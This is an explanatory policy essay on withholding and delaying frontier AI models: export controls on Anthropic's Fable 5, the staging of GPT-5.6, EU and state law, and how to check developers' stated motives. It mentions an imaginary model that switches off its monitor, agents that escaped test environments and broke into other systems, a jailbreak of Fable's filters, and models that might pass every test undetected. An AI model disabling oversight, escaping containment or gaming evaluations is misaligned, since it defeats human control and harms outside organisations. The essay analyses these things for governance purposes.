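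Anthropic has widened access several times, most recently with three levels of access for security teams. Z.ai widened access more drastically by releasing open weights after a short delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the approach of Anthropic and OpenAI, which require registration. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Its release ended the head start, but it may also have given some defenders whom Anthropic had left out their first model of this kind.

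Withholding a model also leaves outsiders with less to examine. VulnCheck found it odd that Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws but publicly identified only one catalogued flaw. Anthropic could hardly have published the others before anyone repaired them. It did let AISI test the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed a step up over earlier models. That counters the suspicion that Anthropic invented the danger, but thousands of users would have found faults that neither Anthropic nor AISI was looking for.

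A company that keeps its best model to itself gains power over everyone who doesn't have it. Understanding AI points out that each release also teaches competitors something, as when rivals copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's o1 within months. A leading company therefore has a selfish reason to withhold a model as well as a public-spirited one, and it could make the same announcement for either. In Anthropic's favour, it gave its competitors Google and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview, though only for cybersecurity. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that the leading companies "largely set their own rules" on severe risks, and wants legal standards and independent checks to take over. These would limit the power of any one company, but they wouldn't give anyone else access to the model.

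### Withholding a finding instead of a model

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's tests of unreleased models had revealed mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms and the methods they used, which is much less than withholding a model.

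The public loses less when a finding is kept secret than when a model is, because people could have used the model for other work, such as writing software or studying proteins. Secrecy about a finding can also be temporary. The companies want everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics, and most of the danger from the finding will be gone once they have. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, after previously expecting the move to take several years. Withholding a model has no comparable end, since the model can look for new weaknesses as soon as defenders have fixed the old ones. However, a finding is easier to leak, because one expert can remember a mathematical idea, while stealing a model requires copying an enormous file.

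Defenders can also act on this warning without the details. Unlike a maintainer who has to repair a software flaw, a bank can adopt the new encryption standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, though it will have more trouble deciding which systems to move first. Official advice on the urgency was also confusing. On 2 December, three federal agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote separately of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

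The Rupture Brief objects that only two companies and the officials they consult now know where the internet's cryptography fails. This worry is fair, especially since the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. But publishing the methods now would give them to criminals before most organisations had switched away from the vulnerable cryptography.

In July, Anthropic chose instead to publish two other results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped researchers at little risk. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", since the world is still choosing its new standards. The July and December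 results involved similar skill, but the risk of disclosing them was very different.

Withholding a finding works only while others can't repeat it. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. Anyone who reads their announcement also learns that there is something to find. Both companies are therefore withholding part of the capability too, by adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

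### When rivals catch up

Defenders' head start loses most of its value once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Each week of restricting Mythos Preview after August prevented less harm than a week in May, because releasing the model would have added less risk by then.

Delaying a model because it behaves badly is different, since the delay protects customers from a fault. Heron, the imaginary programming model, switches off its monitoring tool in one of every fifty long tasks. If customers would give it 10,000 such tasks a day, each day of delay avoids 200 incidents. A competitor's launch doesn't fix Heron, and it reduces the benefit of the delay only if customers take their work to the competitor. If 4,000 of the tasks go to a model that fails 1% of the time, that model causes 40 incidents, so the delay still avoids 160 a day.

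By the same reasoning, OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra would have been just as sensible if a rival had released an equally skilled model the next day. OpenAI might have lost more customers by waiting, but the rival's release would not have made Astra more honest.

Two kinds of unreadiness don't follow this pattern. Delaying a release to build a filter against misuse loses value when rivals catch up, because the people the filter would stop can use a rival's model instead. A model that merely performs poorly may become less worth releasing the longer it is delayed, as Meta found when competitors kept improving while it worked on Behemoth.

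## On which grounds can governments stop or delay a release?

Developers made most of the decisions described so far, but the US government intervened twice in June 2026. It had no law written for AI releases, so it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released, and asked OpenAI to hold back another before its launch. The European Union has such a law. California and New York have passed laws too, but these mostly require developers to publish their plans and follow them.

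### Early access for the US government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber skills and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

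The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. Public release could come much later than the partners' access. An earlier draft allowed 90 days instead of 30, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Trump withdrew that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May because it might slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security, a journal of law and security policy.

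The order covers only the capability ground, and only for cyberattacks. Heron, the imaginary programming model, might be covered because it can write exploits, but its tendency to switch off its monitor wouldn't count, and neither would an ability to design pathogens. The order also gives officials no power to refuse a release when the 30 days end, because it can't be read as authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

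The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the framework's legal basis.

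People who have seen or discussed the text have revealed a little about it. It relies on companies' wish to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and it does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that some details of the test should stay classified, but calls for a public measure of computing power or capability so developers can at least tell whether they are under review.

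### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

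The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick didn't explain the danger in his letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after it refused.

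The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The few flaws found were minor and already known, it says. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

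Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the outputs Amazon obtained added no risk. But if the same trick had also given access to the rest of the model's hacking skills, even a harmless first result would have been a serious warning.

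Anthropic replied that the trick didn't reach that far. It had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a weak jailbreak would unlock only harmless material. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be far more serious, but no tester had found one. The government published no evidence to the contrary, so Anthropic had the better case on the public record.

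Both sides assumed the underlying model was dangerous and argued about whether the safeguards were ready. Doubts about the safeguards apply to Fable but do not explain the ban on Mythos 5 well. Mythos 5's cyber safeguards had already been lifted, and Anthropic relied on vetting users instead. A jailbreak of Fable's filters was not evidence of whether those users could be trusted.

### Is using a model an export?

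Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

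The regulation concerns particular countries, so it is a poor basis for the letter's worldwide ban, which covered ordinary Canadians as well as Russian spies. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if they already applied.

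Commerce could reply that access does give away the technology, because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

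Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. He also suggested another argument, that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, and Lutnick had restricted the models rather than particular answers.

In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress also asked on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

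### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the version without cyber filters, therefore returned first, to users the government had approved. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

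In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the ban.

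According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It didn't define a breach, and it offered no hearing or appeal. The restriction had ended through negotiation, and neither side could cite a test that Fable had failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June.

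Anthropic is drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would make a government's decision easier to predict, but the companies writing it have an interest in setting a high threshold for intervention.

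### The staging of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were unavailable, two White House offices cited security concerns when they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The offices were still building their framework for testing new models. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

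OpenAI complied on 26 June and opened the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But according to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also described the participants as approved by the government.

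OpenAI's own rules didn't require this. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below Critical because it had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but hadn't produced a complete working exploit by itself. The company planned two more weeks of human attempts to break the safeguards, according to Fortune (2026), and used the preview to see how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It also wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

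CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The administration then approved a wide launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The delay lasted 13 days.

The officials' reason for the restriction was the model's capabilities, but neither they nor OpenAI named a result that would have ended or prolonged it. The government's own procedure was also unfinished in June.

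### Voluntary cooperation or a licence?

The administration says it doesn't license AI models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House has said it isn't conducting oversight of them at all, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". According to another article in Just Security, the administration couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory system without authority from Congress, which the June order doesn't claim.

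*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

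"Licensing" is literally correct for Anthropic in June, because the company needed a licence to serve foreign customers and faced criminal penalties if it served them without one. OpenAI received only a request, and its plan for an open launch broke no law. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival, and OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the best path to a broad release. OpenAI therefore had little reason to test whether the request was really optional.

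In one respect, the companies had less protection than a licence would give them. A licence holder usually knows the conditions and can rely on the licence while it meets them. Anthropic got its models back without that assurance and could lose them again the same day it receives another letter.

Still, two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system. Both came before the framework was finished, and OpenAI described its own case as a short-term step. The framework may since have made the process more regular, or it may have given officials a routine way to apply the same pressure. Its text might show which, but it is secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't even know which models the framework covers.

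Despite the dispute, Anthropic and the administration's critics both accept that the government should have some power to restrict models. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. CyberScoop reports that a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Its sponsors were responding to AI agents that had broken into other companies' computers, so the bill, unlike the June measures, deals with how models behave.

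### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failure or misuse could do large-scale harm. The European Commission presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common approximation for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6ND,

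where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion pieces of text would just cross the line. This is a rough guide to capability and no guide to behaviour, so the Commission can also designate models below it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion. It must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It doesn't need permission to release the model. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also promise to proceed only if they themselves judge the systemic risks acceptable.

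Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through an interface or by inspecting its source code. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern", it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate".

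The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department ended in much the same way, but the European procedure is written down and a company can challenge the decision in court.

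European law also covers both grounds. Its definition of systemic risk is based on a model's capabilities, but the code of practice lists loss of human control alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. The Commission could therefore act against a model because humans might lose control of it, even if no criminal had misused it.

Powers under the Act are weakest before release, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted to avoid regulating laboratories, and when they wrote the exemption they could reasonably assume that a model would stay in the laboratory during development.

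The Commission may soon have to decide how far this exemption goes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, as in the Hugging Face incident. In October 2026, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

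Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests outside the Act. Their reading of the wording is plausible, particularly for a model that the developer has never sold. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial meant to gather data, which does not describe an accidental escape well. However, developers of models with systemic risk must deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the agent ran on a model already on the European market, the Commission could argue that this duty also applied during the test.

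Even if the Commission won completely, it could only remove a model from the European market. An American developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it in its own offices.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

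SB 53 regulates internal use more than the European exemption would suggest. A large developer's framework must cover the risk of a model getting around human oversight within the company, and the developer must review its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

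California can't order a developer to postpone or withdraw a model under this law. It can only ask a court to fine the company up to $1 million for each violation, and a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much about every ten minutes. The law does affect releases indirectly, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework promises not to release a model without certain safeguards, releasing it without them is illegal.

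This makes the wording of companies' policies more important and gives companies a reason to promise less. When Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with more flexible language in February, it also reduced what California could hold it to. A company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

New York came closer to prohibiting some releases. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and made the rest similar to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers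 to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It will also create an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but that office won't be able to block a release either.

### Why medicines and aircraft are different

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to the Just Security article on the withdrawn May draft. The article argues for binding review. Such approval would shift the burden of proof from the government to the developer. The manufacturer of a new medicine has to show with controlled trials that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep it off the market without showing that it is harmful.

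| Route | Ground | Who decides | Proof needed | How the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US early access | Cyber capability | The developer, once the NSA director has designated the model | Result of a classified test | After at most 30 days |
| US export controls | Foreign access to a dangerous capability | Commerce Department | An unacceptable risk of diversion, or a need for interim controls | A licence, or withdrawal of the controls |
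| Request to stage GPT-5.6 | Security concerns about capability | White House offices, with OpenAI's agreement | None published | Officials' approval |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk from misuse or from the model's behaviour | European Commission | That a restriction is necessary and appropriate | Compliance or binding commitments |
| California and New York | Risks named in the developer's own framework | The developer | None to the state before release | No state restriction to lift |
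| Approval of medicines | Readiness | The regulator | The maker's evidence of safety and benefit | Approval |

Export controls depend on what a product can do and who might get it. A missile guidance system that works perfectly is more tightly controlled than a faulty one, and its manufacturer can't escape the restriction by improving the product. Makers of medicines and aircraft, by contrast, get approval by improving their products and providing better evidence.

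Aircraft approval would be the more demanding model for AI. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer that relied only on test flights would need three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour, the chance is

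10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

per hour, which is low enough. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model, because its weights don't divide into parts with known failure rates, and safeguards such as refusals and filters can fail together.

Medicine is a closer match, since doctors can accept a drug's results without fully understanding how it works. But a trial with cooperative patients is a poor test of deliberate misuse, and it can miss rare side effects just as tests can miss a model's rare faults. Drug approval is also slow. The FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months, after years of trials, while an open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos Preview's published scores in about 20 weeks. A review that long would have used up the defenders' entire head start, and a Chinese developer could have ignored it.

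Under American drug law, too, approval isn't meant to deal with misuse. The FDA judges whether a drug is ready for patients, and separate rules restrict who can have it because of what it can do. Morphine was accepted as a medicine long ago, but it is still a controlled substance, and pharmacists can't sell it to everyone who asks. An approval system for AI that covered only whether a model was finished would not address misuse. Nor did the export controls of June 2026 establish whether Fable 5 would behave well for the customers who regained access.

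## How can outsiders check the reason a developer gives?

The Commerce Department shut down Claude Fable 5 without publishing evidence that it was dangerous, and developers who withhold a model often ask for the same trust. Most people can't test a withheld model, so they depend on the developer's account of why it was withheld, and the developer may have an interest in leaving that account incomplete.

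A claim that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Simon Willison expected Anthropic's caution over Claude Mythos Preview to be warranted, but called such claims "a great way to build buzz around a new model". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the pattern "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that some of the people behind OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had moved to Anthropic.

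A safety delay can also hide weak results. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model also needed more work. Customers never received GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't test it to check OpenAI's account of its faults.

A developer may also withhold a model because it lacks the computing capacity to serve it. In a draft accidentally made public before the launch, Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to run and wrote that it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information's *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch*. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that sceptics suspected the company couldn't handle the demand. Anthropic replied that safety was its only motive.

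Developers also want to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos* points out that selective release makes copying harder and gives large business customers something others can't buy.

### The case against Mythos Preview

Critics of Mythos Preview often conflated the claim that Anthropic exaggerated the danger with the claim that danger wasn't its real motive. A company can sincerely believe that a harmless model is dangerous, or cite a real danger to hide a shortage of chips. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play" but thought the people panicking about AI hacking were right about the problem.

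In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Davi Ottenheimer argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. He wrote that only seven of the system card's 244 pages covered cybersecurity, that the claim of thousands of unknown flaws appeared only in Anthropic's announcements, and that no partner had confirmed a specific finding. He also examined the Firefox test, in which the model built a working attack in 181 of 250 runs (72.4%), but in only 4.4% when the two most exploitable bugs were excluded. He concluded that the supposed leap was almost negligible.

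The fall means that 72.4% is a poor guide to how many kinds of flaw the model could exploit. But earlier models almost never succeeded with the same two bugs. By Ottenheimer's own account, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the bugs as promising but couldn't turn them into an attack. Mythos Preview could, which matters because a criminal may need only one working attack. The complaint about partners was also soon out of date, because Mozilla credited the model with finding most of the security flaws fixed in Firefox that April.

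AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tried to reproduce Anthropic's best examples with cheap models. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the relevant code and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of text). Only one fully worked out the harder OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledged that this didn't show that such models could find and exploit the flaws by themselves.

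A reader then asked what would happen if the FreeBSD code had already been repaired. AISLE gave the repaired version to six models, three times each, and the models still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. If a scanner with that error rate read 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, it would flag about 6,660 functions that have no flaw, even if it found all 10 that do.

Fort answered that a good system around the model can filter out such errors. AISLE later built one that scans an entire codebase without hints about where to look. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, it detected the FreeBSD flaw again and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The security company Semgrep gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and a general request to find vulnerabilities, but none identified either flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*,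 an essay by a penetration tester, describes Semgrep's experiment and weighs it against AISLE's.

These results leave some doubt about how far ahead Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to the sceptics in *Claude Mythos #2*, points out that Anthropic had told defenders that Opus 4.6 already found serious flaws almost everywhere. There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead at building attacks. On ExploitBench, it reached the most severe level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

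Daniel Stenberg had more direct experience, because the model was used to scan his program curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan found one vulnerability. In a passage reproduced on bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so new vulnerabilities are hard to find in it. The model found many in Firefox, which is larger and more complicated.

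Many of the people in this dispute have a commercial interest in it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that AISLE competes for the same security customers and that Schneier advises AISLE. Anthropic's partners had free use of the model they praised.

### What each motive predicts

Motive is harder to test than capability, because one decision can serve several motives. An observation helps only if one explanation makes it more likely than another does. For danger and scarce capacity as the main motive,

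new odds = old odds × P(observation | danger) / P(observation | capacity).

Suppose someone starts with even odds between the danger explanation and the capacity explanation, then learns that Anthropic gives security organisations free credits and forbids other uses of the model. If they think this was 80% likely under the danger explanation and 20% likely under the capacity explanation, the odds become four to one in favour of danger. Learning that Anthropic's own staff still use the model wouldn't change the odds, because that would be expected under either explanation.

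| Possible main motive | What one would expect | What happened with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from malicious users | Defenders go first, outsiders can confirm the hacking skills, and release waits for filters | All of this, though outsiders could confirm only some of the claims |
| Publicity | Dramatic claims that outsiders can't check, then a sale | Dramatic claims and a public version in nine weeks, but also a government test |
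| Scarce or costly computing | High prices, few customers of any kind, and release when capacity grows | High prices and few customers, but free credits and a ban on non-security work |
| Fear of copying | No access for rivals, and protection against distillation before release | Distillation filters in June, but access for Google and Microsoft in April |
| Poor performance or unsafe behaviour | Little use by staff, and a better or safer model before release | Wide use by staff, and a successor that Anthropic rated slightly worse behaved |

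Anthropic said in April that it was waiting for filters, but Marcus treated the June release as proof that the danger had been hype. Before the launch, Anthropic also had outsiders run adversarial tests on the filtered model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written after its author had used Fable 5, judged the cautious roll-out justified.

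By June, Anthropic had also built its filters against distillation. It had agreed that spring to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, Parekh reported in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. The release would therefore be expected whether Anthropic had been waiting for filters, for chips, or for a way to keep competitors from learning too much.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI urged Anthropic to release a filtered version in April, even if it refused too many cybersecurity requests or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic did roughly that two months later. Mowshowitz quotes Barak and disagrees, arguing that defenders needed a head start. He also quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a release in early March with hurried safeguards would have caused tens of billions of dollars in damage. Greenblatt had low confidence in this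 figure and isn't a cybersecurity expert.

Amodei offered a different kind of evidence in October, after Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February and kept it from the public until June because its cyber safeguards weren't ready. The article adds that Anthropic probably lost a good part of its several-month lead by waiting.

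A real sacrifice is better evidence of a developer's motive than a statement of concern. Anthropic's staff had the model for much of the time it was withheld, so the company kept some of the benefit. And if Anthropic didn't have enough chips to sell the model widely, waiting cost it less than Amodei suggests.

Danger was probably a real motive but probably not the only one, as the word "largely" in Anthropic's system card already suggested. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have released a filtered version in April if it had had plenty of chips. To find out, they would need to know when the filters first met Anthropic's standard and how much computing capacity the company had set aside for a launch.

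### What different checks can establish

Critics can use a system card against the company that wrote it, as Ottenheimer did when he found the 4.4% figure in Anthropic's. But the developer chooses which tests to run and what to leave out. Some tests have also become too easy to compare strong models. For example, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had perfect scores on Cybench.

A system card is weaker evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's system card in *Claude Mythos*, thought the company's many tests would probably expose a severe fault in a model of this level. But he also thought a model that happened to learn fairly simple strategies undetected during training could use them to pass every test.

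In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie asked for the rate of false alarms, which was missing from the launch. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That figure doesn't show how many other reports the model produced or how many of those were wrong. By November, outside firms had confirmed most of the open-source findings they had checked, which answers part of the question.

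Even a published rate can mislead if the developer doesn't define what it counts. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that the curl maintainers eventually accepted as vulnerabilities only five (11%) of the 45 supposed ones from Anthropic's scanner. But 41 of the 45 (91%) identified a real problem, usually an ordinary bug. Anthropic could honestly publish either percentage as the scanner's accuracy.

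Outside testers can confirm that a model has an ability, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Mythos Preview, but they rarely learn why the developer is withholding the model. The developer usually decides who gets access and for how long. Stenberg signed a contract to use Mythos Preview, waited for weeks, and was then offered a scan run by someone else instead. Testers who have a model for a few days can't observe how it behaves over a month of work, and they may receive an early snapshot, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.

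Some results have to stay secret for a while. At the launch, maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so Anthropic could describe only the repaired ones in detail and published hashes for others. It planned to disclose each flaw 135 days after reporting it privately. Outsiders can count the mistakes as well as the successes if Anthropic eventually reveals the text behind every hash, and they should question any results it leaves out.

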